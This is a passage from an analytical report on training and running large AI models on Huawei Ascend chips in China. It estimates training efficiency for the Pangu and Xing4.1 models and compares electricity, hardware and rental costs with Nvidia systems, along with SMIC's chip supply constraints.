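With 8 stages and 16 batches, the chips would be idle 30 per cent of the time (7/23). Huawei's engineers gave each chip six thin slices of the model instead of one thick one, which multiplied the number of short tasks by six and cut the idle share to 6.8 per cent (7/103). This and careful balancing raised the share of peak used to 43 per cent. Merging small operations and overlapping communication with computing added the remaining nine percentage points.

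These numbers are enough to estimate how long the run took:

training time = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak used)

The 6 stands for two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Pangu Ultra needed 6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion operations, or about 1.07 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Its chips had 64 gigabytes of memory each, which matches the Ascend 910B, an older chip that does between 0.3 and 0.4 PFLOPS in BF16 depending on the version. At 0.35 PFLOPS per chip, the whole cluster had a peak of about 2,870 PFLOPS and achieved 1,490. Dividing the operations by that speed gives 7.2 million seconds, or 83 days (73 to 97 days across the range of chip speeds). At the earlier 43 per cent, the same job would have taken 100 days, so the final round of tuning saved about two and a half weeks. About 3,700 H100s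 running at 40 per cent of their peak could have done the job in 83 days.

In Huawei's tests, the finished Pangu Ultra slightly outscored DeepSeek's R1, then three months old and the best-known Chinese reasoning model. It scored 74.2 to R1's 71.5 on graduate-level science questions and 80.8 to 79.8 on a mathematics competition. Before post-training, Pangu Ultra scored 97 on one reading test where DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, scored 51, and 61 on another where V3 scored 89. Such large gaps in both directions suggest that Pangu's training data resembled some of the tests, and they make the comparison hard to trust.

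Leading laboratories had by then mostly moved to mixture-of-experts models, and Huawei's second paper, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), covers one with 718 billion parameters. It was much harder on the cluster. At first, 4,000 chips ran at 18.9 per cent of their peak and processed 610,000 tokens per second. The team found three main causes:

- The software sent messages between experts without distinguishing fast links inside a server from slow ones between servers.
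- Intermediate results filled the memory.
- Popular experts overloaded some chips while others waited.

The engineers split the traffic into two levels, moved some intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory and recomputed others, and shifted the model's experts between chips as demand changed. With 6,000 chips they reached 30 per cent of peak performance and 1.46 million tokens per second, which was 2.4 times the earlier throughput with 1.5 times as many chips. Further tuning for a smaller model raised the share of peak used by 35 per cent in relative terms, according to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). The new share would be about 40 per cent if the starting point was the same 30 per cent.

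DeepSeek's V3 is nearly the same size as Pangu Ultra MoE, which allows a rough comparison with Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek reported in its 2024 paper on V3 that training on 2,048 H800s took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 1,500 tokens per second per chip. The figure for Pangu Ultra MoE was about 240. The H800 does nearly three times as much arithmetic as a 910B in BF16, and DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in FP8, which the 910B doesn't support. Those two differences could account for most of the sixfold gap, so Huawei's network and software may account for fairly little of it once its own engineers had tuned them.

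Huawei rated Pangu Ultra MoE about equal to R1. The two papers are good evidence that Ascend chips could handle every stage of training by early 2025, for models designed by Huawei, which makes the chips.

### Attempts with other companies' models

DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascends. Epoch AI writes that it could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia's chips. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times in August 2025, and it is unclear from it whether the chips, the links or the software failed.

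The Pangu papers suggest one reason why Huawei succeeded with its own models but failed with DeepSeek's at about the same time. Before training Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei's team simulated about 10,000 possible designs and chose one that suited the Ascend. In the simulation, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15 per cent faster than an otherwise identical one with 66. DeepSeek had designed its earlier models around Nvidia's chips, and a design that suits one chip can work poorly on another.

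The next widely reported success was Zhipu's, in January 2026. The all-Huawei model that the New York Times mentioned was almost certainly GLM-Image, an image generator that Zhipu released that month, although the description sounds like one of the company's main language models. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, and Zhipu built the larger part of it on a language model from 2025. Training it was a small test of a cluster, not comparable to training the language models on which Chinese and American laboratories spend most of their computing power.

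In June, a team did only the later part of the training, called post-training, for a much larger model. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Huawei and three research institutes in Shenzhen post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The training was "full-parameter", meaning the team updated the entire model. Many groups save memory by adjusting only a small add-on.

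The claim is believable, because at 16 bytes per parameter the job needed about 26 terabytes of memory, and 1,000 of these chips have 128 terabytes. The source is a social media post by the Shenzhen government, and Feng mentions neither the amount of training nor any test of whether the model improved. DeepSeek did not take part. The project shows that Huawei's software can run the forward and backward passes of a training step on a very large model, but it doesn't show whether a cluster of these chips could have trained V4-Pro from scratch.

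Meituan, a food-delivery company that also develops AI models, first released LongCat-2.0 as a preview. Chi and Xu report that the model completed full training in June on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese AI chips, more than six times as many as Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. If the figure is right, this is the largest reported training run on Chinese chips, but Chi and Xu do not name the chipmaker or say how efficiently the cluster worked. Shen's article that month covers the preview version too, so Shen apparently either does not count LongCat-2.0 among China's top models or was not convinced about its pre-training.

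Chi and Xu add that ByteDance has confirmed pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. ByteDance gives away the parameters of these models, which are not its main commercial ones, and describes the work as experience for larger training runs later. Starting with these models is a sensible way to learn to use unfamiliar hardware, and it also shows that ByteDance is still cautious.

### China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview

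China Telecom, one of the three large state-owned telecom operators, has the best-documented training run by a company other than Huawei. It published a technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), and released the model, Xing4.1-Preview, for anyone to download. It then formally launched the model on 4 December, according to *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (Tan, 2026). The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them per token. China Telecom pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, about as many chips as in 21 of Huawei's 384-chip supernodes.

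Like the Pangu team, China Telecom designed its model around the chip. The 910C is good at multiplying large matrices but has less capacity for other operations, such as rescaling numbers or choosing experts, and relatively little memory bandwidth. Each layer adds some of these other operations, so the engineers compared a 60-layer model with a 45-layer one that had wider experts and about the same total size. The 45-layer model trained about 10 per cent faster.

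Supernodes let them get rid of the pipeline altogether. A pipeline's main benefit is to save memory, since no chip has to hold the whole model. China Telecom instead spread the parameters of every layer over the chips within a supernode. Just before a layer is needed, the chips collect its parameters over the fast network, use them and discard them. Each supernode has its own full copy of the model, so only the adjustments cross the slower network, and they do so while the chips are computing something else. In a test on 1,024 processors a training step fell from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds, which is 14 per cent more work in the same time. (The paper's summary gives 16.1 per cent.)

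The other gains came from ordinary engineering. A newer training method called Muon needs whole matrices, and at first every chip that held a piece of a matrix repeated the same calculation. Assigning each matrix to a single chip cut the step time by another 9 per cent. The team also reserved some CPU cores for feeding the AI chips, because a delay there can hold up the whole cluster. QbitAI's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) puts the gain from reserving cores at 5 to 10 per cent with all 8,192 chips, and the gain from all the changes to the training system at 15 to 30 per cent.

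China Telecom's comparison with Nvidia is harder to judge, because the team did not say which Nvidia chip it used, which AI model it ran, or how well it had tuned the Nvidia chip. During a livestream, the team said that its 910Cs had at first been 60 per cent as efficient as the same amount of Nvidia computing power, and that tuning had raised this to 93 per cent. The "same amount" presumably refers to rated speed. If so, a 910C, which has 78 per cent of an H100's rated speed in BF16, would do about 73 per cent as much work as an H100, which would be an excellent result.

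The comparison also doesn't show what share of the processors' peak was used. The 1,024-processor test allows a rough estimate for very long texts. Each step processed 16 texts of 262,144 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens in 31.8 seconds. Multiplying those tokens by the model's parameters takes about 13 PFLOPS, which is only 2 to 3 per cent of the processors' peak, depending on whether the paper counts a 910C as one processor or two. This estimate leaves out attention, which takes a lot of extra arithmetic over such long texts. Later changes also made the steps faster, and most pre-training uses much shorter texts, so the main run must have been considerably more efficient. Huawei published its share of peak for both Pangu models, but without the same figure for Xing4.1-Preview, the 93 per cent is difficult to interpret.

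Xing4.1-Preview shared third place for agent tasks, with 96.2 points, in the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation. Zhidongxi's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026) lists the two leaders as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, each with 96.6. Xing4.1-Preview also came third in coding, ten points ahead of an older DeepSeek V4 Flash. These results are strong for its size and make it competitive in the class below the leading models. The Flash models are their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and a test on which several models score above 96 cannot distinguish the best models from good ones.

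### From 285 billion parameters to a leading model

The formula for training time also shows that this run may have been modest. China Telecom does not emphasise in its paper how much text it used, but 20 trillion tokens would be typical. The table applies the formula to that amount and then to a model with 40 trillion parameters, the top of the range that Huawei's Liao Heng expects Chinese companies to attempt. The estimate for the larger model assumes that it would use 1 trillion parameters per token, about the same proportion as MiniMax's M4, and learn from 100 trillion tokens.

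| Model | Operations | Cluster | Share of peak used | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion parameters per token, 20 trillion tokens | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, BF16 | 30% | 12 days |
| 1 trillion parameters per token, 100 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, BF16 | 30% | 9.9 years |
| 1 trillion parameters per token, 100 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 256,000 Ascend 950DTs, FP8 | 35% | 78 days |

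The shares of peak performance are also assumptions. The 35 per cent is Huawei's figure for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and the share may be lower in a larger cluster. Even if these inputs are wrong by a factor of two or three, a leading next-generation model needs perhaps a hundred times as much arithmetic as Xing4.1-Preview. Pangu Ultra probably needed about five times as much as Xing4.1-Preview because it was a dense model.

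Larger models also bring new faults. China Telecom is now training one with more than a trillion parameters on Ascends, and in late November it livestreamed the control screens for three days. QbitAI reports that the model at first predicted text better than the 285-billion-parameter one but did worse in tests, which should not happen. The engineers traced this to the training and inference software, which computed slightly different results from the same parameters. The smaller model had tolerated differences of around one per cent, but for the larger one the engineers had to go through the network layer by layer until the two programs agreed to within 8 parts in 100 million. Training data that had caused no trouble before also made the error jump suddenly. A laboratory that uses mature software has fewer of these problems and can more often find someone who has already solved them.

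### How good Huawei's software is

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, includes a compiler that turns a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, ready-made versions of common operations, and software that moves data between chips. Huawei released it in 2018, more than a decade after CUDA. Epoch AI considers it far less mature than CUDA and difficult to work with.

Tools written for other chips run on Ascends, but not well. In *HyperParallel-FSDP*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Huawei and Zhejiang University, tested the standard method for distributing a model in PyTorch, the program that most AI researchers use. That method does some bookkeeping for every operation and packs many parameters into one large message, then unpacks them on arrival. Packing makes sense on an ordinary network, where each message adds a fixed delay. Inside a supernode that delay is small,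 so packing mostly wastes time. Their own software, written for supernodes, shortened a training step by 29.7 per cent on eight Ascend 910Cs. It also beat Megatron, Nvidia's training program, by 25.5 per cent on 64.

The same software trained a model with 505 billion parameters on a full supernode of 384 chips at 421,000 tokens per second, and this method's communication took up only 2.9 per cent of each step. Sun and colleagues' result supports Huawei's view that a well-designed system wastes little time on its network, at least within a single supernode. The test did not use the links between supernodes, which are about ten times slower. A customer who installed only the usual tools would have had a noticeably slower machine.

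Researchers who switch to Chinese chips also lose the use of much published work. Members of the China Telecom team said that nearly all academic code is written for CUDA, so a group that switches has to start from scratch and reproduce each result itself. They mentioned an industry rumour that the older 910B, out of the box, was a fifteenth as efficient as Nvidia's H200. The figure is hearsay, but a newcomer could easily have got such a result by running a model whose operations nobody had yet adapted to the chip.

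Epoch AI thinks the shortage of chips could lead Chinese laboratories to fix much of this. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading laboratories used its chips as intensively as they could, found the slow parts and told Nvidia about them. Chinese laboratories now have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei, since they cannot make up for inefficient code by buying more chips. Huawei would learn which operations new models need and could improve both CANN and its next chips. Chinese companies also publish more of their designs than most American ones do, which makes it easier to share what they learn.

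There are signs that this is happening. The supernode software by Sun and colleagues is open source, and China Telecom built its own training system on it. Huawei counted more than 40 models trained from scratch on Ascends and CANN by September 2026, according to QbitAI, but the count does not separate large language models from small models for weather or medical images. A state-owned company raised its efficiency from 60 to 93 per cent of Nvidia's, if the figures are correct, but it had close support from Huawei. Smaller laboratories may not get that much help.

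The argument is also weak because scarcity encourages laboratories to tune whatever chips they have, and those with Nvidia chips will tune for Nvidia. Epoch AI itself finds that the cycle has barely begun and that CANN is still years behind. In addition, an engineer who spends three months making a new kind of attention work on an Ascend cannot spend that time improving the model. No efficiency figure includes this lost time.

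### What Nvidia's chips are still for

Chinese laboratories mainly keep Nvidia's chips for pre-training their strongest models. Inference has moved to Chinese chips much faster, because an operator can test a new chip on a small share of requests and switch back if it fails. A pre-training run can occupy most of a laboratory's chips for months, and managers remember losses like the failure of R2. Official guidance on H200 imports reportedly encourages the same division. Nvidia's chips also suit early experiments better, since researchers can start from other people's code.

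DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to unnamed industry sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek is better prepared than it was for R2, because it has since written its own inference software for Ascend chips and runs a commercial service on them. But TechNode does not say whether the plan covers pre-training, and DeepSeek has abandoned a similar plan once before.

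Alibaba has made a firmer statement about chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on an earnings call that the company is already using them to train the next Qwen model, as TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports. Wu also said that Chinese computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Chief executives have to be careful about what they tell investors, so Alibaba is probably doing some real training on these chips. But "training" could mean anything from the full pre-training of the largest Qwen model to post-training of a small one. If either company pre-trains its best model on Chinese chips and that model matches its rivals, that will be stronger evidence than any run so far.

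## What the clusters cost in electricity and money

A cluster of weak chips needs more chips, power and floor space than a cluster of strong ones to do the same work. Whether that makes it expensive depends on their prices and on the buyer's alternatives. Tobin listed high electricity use among the weaknesses of Chinese-made chips, and engineering estimates support this for Huawei's systems. But electricity is a small part of the cost of a Chinese cluster. The hardware costs many times as much, and by late 2026 state-owned buyers were paying far more for it than the prices used in published comparisons.

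### Electricity per unit of computing

The most detailed estimates are for the CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces SemiAnalysis's figures, which cover the whole system, including networking and storage.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
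| Total power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 times |
| Power per chip (kilowatts) | 1.46 | 2.01 | 0.72 times |
| Watts per TFLOPS in BF16 | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 times |
| Watts per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth | 455 | 252 | 1.8 times |

Each Ascend chip, with its share of the rest of the machine, draws less power than a Blackwell chip. But it does less than a third as much arithmetic, so Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per unit of computing.

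The current version of the SemiAnalysis article, by Patel and colleagues, gives a wider gap. It says the CloudMatrix takes 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's rack and 2.5 times as much energy per operation, or 2.6 times in the subtitle. The computing speeds have not changed, so the difference must come from the power estimates. If the CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts, Nvidia's rack would draw 145 kilowatts at a ratio of 2.3, about 134 at 2.5 and about 129 at 2.6. SemiAnalysis probably revised its estimate for one of the machines without updating every figure.

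BF16 is also a favourable format for Huawei, because the 910C's fastest format is 8-bit, while Blackwell can use FP4. With each chip in its fastest format, Huawei's system needs almost five times as much electricity per operation. Memory bandwidth usually matters more in decode, and Huawei's system needs only 1.8 times as much electricity per unit of bandwidth.

Most of the 910C's logic dies came from TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues, so SMIC is not the main reason for the clusters' high electricity use. TSMC made the dies on an older process than Blackwell's, and older transistors use more energy per operation. The network also adds to the electricity bill, because the CloudMatrix has 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, where Nvidia uses copper cables inside its rack.

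The same method gives only a rough range for the Ascend 950, whose two logic dies are about 40 per cent smaller than the 910C's. Each chip and its share of the system would draw about 0.9 kilowatts if power fell in proportion to die size, or 1.46 kilowatts if it did not fall at all. A 950 supernode would then use between 2.2 and 3.6 times as much electricity per FP8 operation as the GB200 system. The ratio is the same in FP4, which the 950 supports, so the newer chip has probably narrowed the gap for customers who can use 4-bit numbers.

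The electricity gap may be even narrower on real jobs. In DeepSeek's tests, one Nvidia B200 did the work of just under three Ascend 950DTs in prefill and three to four in decode. With the power figures above, the Ascends would use 1.2 to 2 times as much electricity as the B200 in prefill and 1.3 to 2.9 times as much in decode.

Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. If that is right, Nvidia's newest systems would be 12 to 20 times as efficient as Huawei's, but chipmakers tend to test new chips on tasks that suit them. Chinese companies cannot buy Rubin anyway, so Nvidia's H20 is a more relevant comparison. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese chips are 30 to 50 per cent less power-efficient than the H20, which means they use 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work.

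### A year's electricity bill

A CloudMatrix 384 running at full load all year uses about 4,900 megawatt-hours. Tom's Hardware gives an average Chinese electricity price of $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022 and $56 in some regions in 2025. The annual bill is about $274,000 at the lower price and $444,000 at the higher one.

The purchase price is less certain. TrendForce cites $8 million, which it traces through another website to the Financial Times, and says the cost and power needs put the system out of reach of smaller companies. Wccftech calls $8 million almost three times the price of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which implies a little under $3 million for the rack.

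An order by China Mobile, the largest state-owned telecom operator, is one way to check the price. In August 2026 the company chose suppliers for 3,840 Ascend chips at its Hohhot data centre for about 1.29 billion yuan before tax, according to Kuai Keji's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). The four suppliers' shares were 1,920, 768, 768 and 384 chips, all multiples of 384, so China Mobile was almost certainly buying ten 384-chip CloudMatrix supernodes. They cost an average of 129 million yuan each, or about $19.4 million at the exchange rate of roughly 6.66 yuan to the dollar in Li (2026), *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift*.

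The table spreads both prices over five years, without interest.

| | At the $8 million reported in 2025 | At China Mobile's price, $19.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per year | $1.6 million | $3.9 million |
| Electricity, per year, at $56 per megawatt-hour | $0.27 million | $0.27 million |
| Electricity as a share of the two | 15% | 7% |
| The same share at $90.70 per megawatt-hour | 22% | 10% |

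Hardware makes up most of the cost in every case. The power estimates leave out the building's cooling, but even if cooling added a quarter to the electricity bill, electricity would stay below 30 per cent of the total cost.

Nvidia racks supplying the same 300 PFLOPS would use about $119,000 of electricity a year, about $155,000 less than Huawei's CloudMatrix. Over five years the difference comes to less than $800,000, on a machine that costs between $8 million and $19 million. Guo may be right that Chinese clusters need several times as much electricity, but the extra electricity does not make them expensive.

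### The power subsidies

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were also cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that use Chinese chips. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, technology companies had complained to regulators that Chinese chips cost more to run, and provinces with many data centres, such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, responded with the discounts. Data centres with foreign chips do not qualify.

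Many outlets reported the electricity discounts, but the evidence comes from one newspaper. Deccan Chronicle's *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* and Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) both credit the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The report is plausible, because Chinese provinces often compete for investment with cheap power. The discounts may have changed since.

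A 50 per cent discount on electricity would nearly cancel Huawei's disadvantage. A CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's system, so at half price its power would cost 1.15 times as much per operation as Nvidia's at full price. Compared with an H20, the bill would be the same or lower. The subsidy is worth about $137,000 a year per CloudMatrix, which is too little to change whether a centre makes money, but it gives technology companies one less reason to complain about having to buy Chinese chips. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, interprets the policy as an attempt to exploit cheap and abundant power, one of China's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

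### What Huawei's chips cost in 2026

Epoch AI compares the performance per dollar of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300. A B300 costs roughly $40,000. The 950DT has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000. On that assumption, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Purchases by state-owned operators suggest that $20,000 is too low an estimate of what buyers pay per chip. The prices in the table are per chip and include the rest of the system.

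| Purchase in 2026 | Chips | Total (billion yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, April | 6,208 | 2.06 | 332,000 |
| China Mobile, August | 3,840 | 1.29 | 336,000 |
| China Mobile, October | 20,480 | 11.6 to 11.7 | about 570,000 |
| China Telecom, November (price cap) | about 42,000 | 22.8 | about 544,000 |

Kuai Keji is the source for the first two rows. The October figures come from Zhidongxi's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) and include 448 network switches and 82 sets of storage equipment. Brokerage analysts cited in East Money's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026) arrived at the same 570,000 yuan per chip. One winner's contract, 2.63 billion yuan for 4,096 chips, works out to 642,000 yuan per chip, but that price includes tax, according to Sean's *China Mobile AI Cards* (2026). Without China's 13 per cent value-added tax, the price is 568,000 yuan.

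China Telecom's tender for 5,248 servers is capped at 25.8 billion yuan including tax, according to CNFOL's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026). The table's figures exclude tax and are based on an assumed eight chips per server. Bids are due on 7 December, and the final price may be below the cap.

The jump in October probably reflects a change of chip. Each of the five winners' shares is a multiple of 1,024, the size of the Ascend 950 supernodes that Huawei now sells, and most are not multiples of 384. CNFOL describes one winner's machines as Ascend-based. If these are Ascend 950s, China Mobile paid 70 per cent more per chip for two-thirds of the 910C's 8-bit speed. The newer chip adds FP8 and FP4, and the later order may include more networking and storage, but these probably don't explain the whole increase. Memory is scarce and Huawei cannot meet demand, so it has little reason to sell cheaply.

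The October price is about $86,000 per chip, more than four times Epoch AI's assumption. The two are not strictly comparable, because the October price covers a whole system and Epoch AI's figure covers only the chip. If the rest of an Nvidia system doubled the cost of a B300 to $80,000, an assumption that favours Huawei, a dollar would buy about seven times as much FP4 arithmetic from Nvidia as from Huawei, and twice as much bandwidth.

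This price gap is for the world market. Inside China, export controls and Beijing's own import limits have made Nvidia's chips far more expensive. The next table uses October asking prices in China of 6 million yuan for an Nvidia server with H200s and 20 million yuan for one with Blackwell chips, and assumes that each server has eight chips. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but reads memory faster, at 4.8 terabytes per second.

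| Chip | Price (yuan) | Yuan per PFLOPS, 8-bit | Yuan per terabyte per second of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, China Mobile in August | 336,000 | 224,000 | 105,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, at China Mobile's October price | 570,000 | 570,000 | 143,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 750,000 | 375,000 | 156,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chip | 2,500,000 | 500,000 | 313,000 |

The 910C is the cheapest per unit of both arithmetic and bandwidth, but Huawei makes it largely from stockpiled foreign parts that will run out. The 950DT costs more per unit of arithmetic than either Nvidia chip, but less per unit of bandwidth. In decode, the three to four 950DTs that replace one B200 would cost 1.7 to 2.3 million yuan, slightly less than the B200. China Mobile may have bought some 950PRs, which would be much worse value for bandwidth.

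Huawei's clusters are therefore expensive by world standards but competitive in China, at least for inference. That would change quickly if Beijing let in more H200s. A year earlier an H200 server cost about a third as much, and at that price it would provide more arithmetic and bandwidth for the money than either of Huawei's chips.

Even rich companies would struggle to pay for the clusters needed for the largest training runs. A cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950s would cost about 146 billion yuan ($22 billion) at the October price. Li says China Mobile plans to spend a little over 100 billion yuan on AI computing in all of 2027.

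### Space, cooling and grid connections

The CloudMatrix fills 16 racks and Nvidia's system fills one, but the CloudMatrix is faster in total, so Huawei needs almost ten times as many racks for the same BF16 speed. The full Atlas 950 is denser, at about 50 PFLOPS of FP8 per cabinet, but a GB200 rack has 360. China has plenty of cheap land in its western provinces, where operators have put many large data centres, so the main costs of the extra space are the building and the longer cables.

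Heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* points out that drawing almost four times as much power makes a CloudMatrix harder to cool. However, its heat is spread across more racks. An average CloudMatrix rack produces about 35 kilowatts of heat, while a GB200 rack produces 145, which only liquid cooling can remove. Newer Chinese systems are losing this advantage. China Telecom's tender requires liquid cooling for all the servers, with metal plates that carry coolant across the chips.

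Governments also pay for some of the cooling. Beijing's city government has supported data centres that lower the ratio of their total power use to the power their computers use, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. Guangdong has put some data centres under the sea so that they need less cooling equipment.

Delay may be the most serious consequence of using more power. China as a whole has plenty of electricity, but a data centre also needs a substation to connect it to the grid. Sean cites industry sources who told Shanghai Securities News that a data hall takes four to five months to build, while approval for its substation takes about 18 months.

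When a site has a fixed power connection, less efficient chips limit its computing power as well as raising its electricity bill. Ignoring cooling, a 100-megawatt substation could supply 179 CloudMatrix systems with a total of 54 EFLOPS in BF16, or 690 of Nvidia's racks with 124 EFLOPS. A company that wants more Huawei chips than its substation can power has to wait for another substation or split the cluster between sites. Huawei's 256,000-chip cluster would need about 225 to 370 megawatts, depending on how much power an Ascend 950 draws.

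### The cost of engineers

Engineers' time is harder to price. If China Telecom's engineers really raised its 8,192 Ascends from 60 to 93 per cent of Nvidia's efficiency, the cluster now does 55 per cent more work, equivalent to adding about 4,500 chips. At the August price, those chips would have cost about 1.5 billion yuan. On the generous assumption of a hundred engineers each paid 1 million yuan a year, the team would cost 100 million yuan a year.

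For a small customer, by contrast, five such engineers would cost nearly as much in one year as sixteen Ascends, which cost 5.4 million yuan at the same price. The fixed cost of engineers favours large operators and helps explain why smaller companies that know Nvidia's software prefer to keep using it.

Big buyers can also make the supplier do some of the engineering. China Telecom's tender includes performance tuning and testing, CNFOL reports. Bidders pay for the tests, and China Telecom will reject equipment that does not perform well enough in a working cluster. Part of the high price per chip therefore covers work that a buyer of bare servers would have to do itself.

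### Renting instead of buying

Companies can rent a cluster instead of buying one. Huawei's cloud business began renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September 2026 and is due to offer them abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

In a tender in Qinghai province, a subsidiary of the state operator China Unicom budgeted 1.758 billion yuan for five years' use of a cluster with 256 servers and 4,608 PFLOPS (Yan, 2026, *总预算约17.58亿元 青海联通绿电智算启动4608PFLOPS算力服务招标*). If each server has eight chips, this comes to 19.6 yuan (about $2.90) per card-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. The budget is an upper limit, and Yan doesn't name the chip or the number format for the PFLOPS figure.

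An Ascend 950 bought at China Mobile's October price costs about 13 yuan per hour over five years, plus roughly half a yuan for electricity. Renting, at 19.6 yuan per hour, looks about 45 per cent more expensive, but that price also has to cover the building, staff, interest and the owner's profit. At 13.5 yuan per hour, owning a chip is cheaper than renting only if it is in use more than about 70 per cent of the time. The bought and rented chips may differ greatly in speed, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

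Either price is low compared with what a popular service can earn. DeepSeek's live service took in about 118 yuan an hour for each 950DT at off-peak prices, more than eight times the hourly cost of owning the chip. Few companies have DeepSeek's demand or its ability to reuse cached text, and the revenue also has to cover training. But an operator with enough customers can evidently make money on these chips even at the prices of late 2026.

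As evidence that renting is expensive, Tobin notes that Zhipu's and MiniMax's cloud bills far exceeded their revenue. This shows that developing AI models was unprofitable for them at the time, but not that renting costs more than owning. A start-up has to train its next model before customers pay for it, whether it rents or owns its cluster, and owning adds a large upfront bill. At the October price, as many chips as in the Qinghai tender would cost nearly 1.2 billion yuan.

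Renting Nvidia's chips abroad avoids the inflated prices in China, and until November 2026 it was probably the cheapest way for a Chinese company to get a large amount of computing power. The American rule on remote access requires a licence for all but small clusters. A company planning a training run of several months now has to consider whether it might lose access halfway through. Huawei's clusters cost more per unit of computing than Nvidia's do outside China, but no American rule can cut off a cluster already running in Inner Mongolia.

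## Whether China can make enough chips to fill the clusters

Clustering makes a chip shortage worse because every job needs more chips. Matching Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would take about 46 million Ascend 950s, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds. Only about 320,000 of them will be 950DTs, the version suited to training. Those would fill one of the 256,000-chip clusters Liao Heng described, with enough left over for seven full-size supernodes.

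The shortage is already affecting customers. Huawei's older 910C had sold out in China by late August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). DeepSeek alone had bought 160,000 Huawei chips by early September, according to a headline on HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* page (2026). In *全国500座智算中心*, an article on the business site Huxiu, Liu Xihe (2026) puts this year's demand for Chinese AI chips at 4.2 million or more and SMIC's capacity at about 2.6 million.

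An AI chip needs both a processor and memory, and Huawei has trouble getting enough of either.

### Processors from SMIC

A chip layer that SMIC has to expose four times takes roughly four times as much machine time as one it exposes once, and each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the ones before it. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a phone chip made on SMIC's N+3 process found denser transistors than before, but much lower efficiency than foreign rivals achieve. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area.

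Defects limit how large a die SMIC can make economically. If they fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without one is:

yield = e<sup>−(defects per unit of area × die area)</sup>

Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, whose die measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those dies worked, the wafer would have about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that rate to larger dies and ignores the space lost at the wafer's edge.

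| Die | Area (square millimetres) | Share without a defect | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 19 |
| Near the largest a machine can print | 800 | 12% | 11 |

Each Ascend has two logic dies, so one wafer would provide 31 Ascend 950s or nine 910Cs. The 950 is slower, but a wafer of 950s would still supply about twice as much total computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, so smaller dies were a sensible choice. The 70 per cent yield is only an illustration, because SMIC does not publish its yields. Huawei can also sell some of the faulty dies in its weaker variants.

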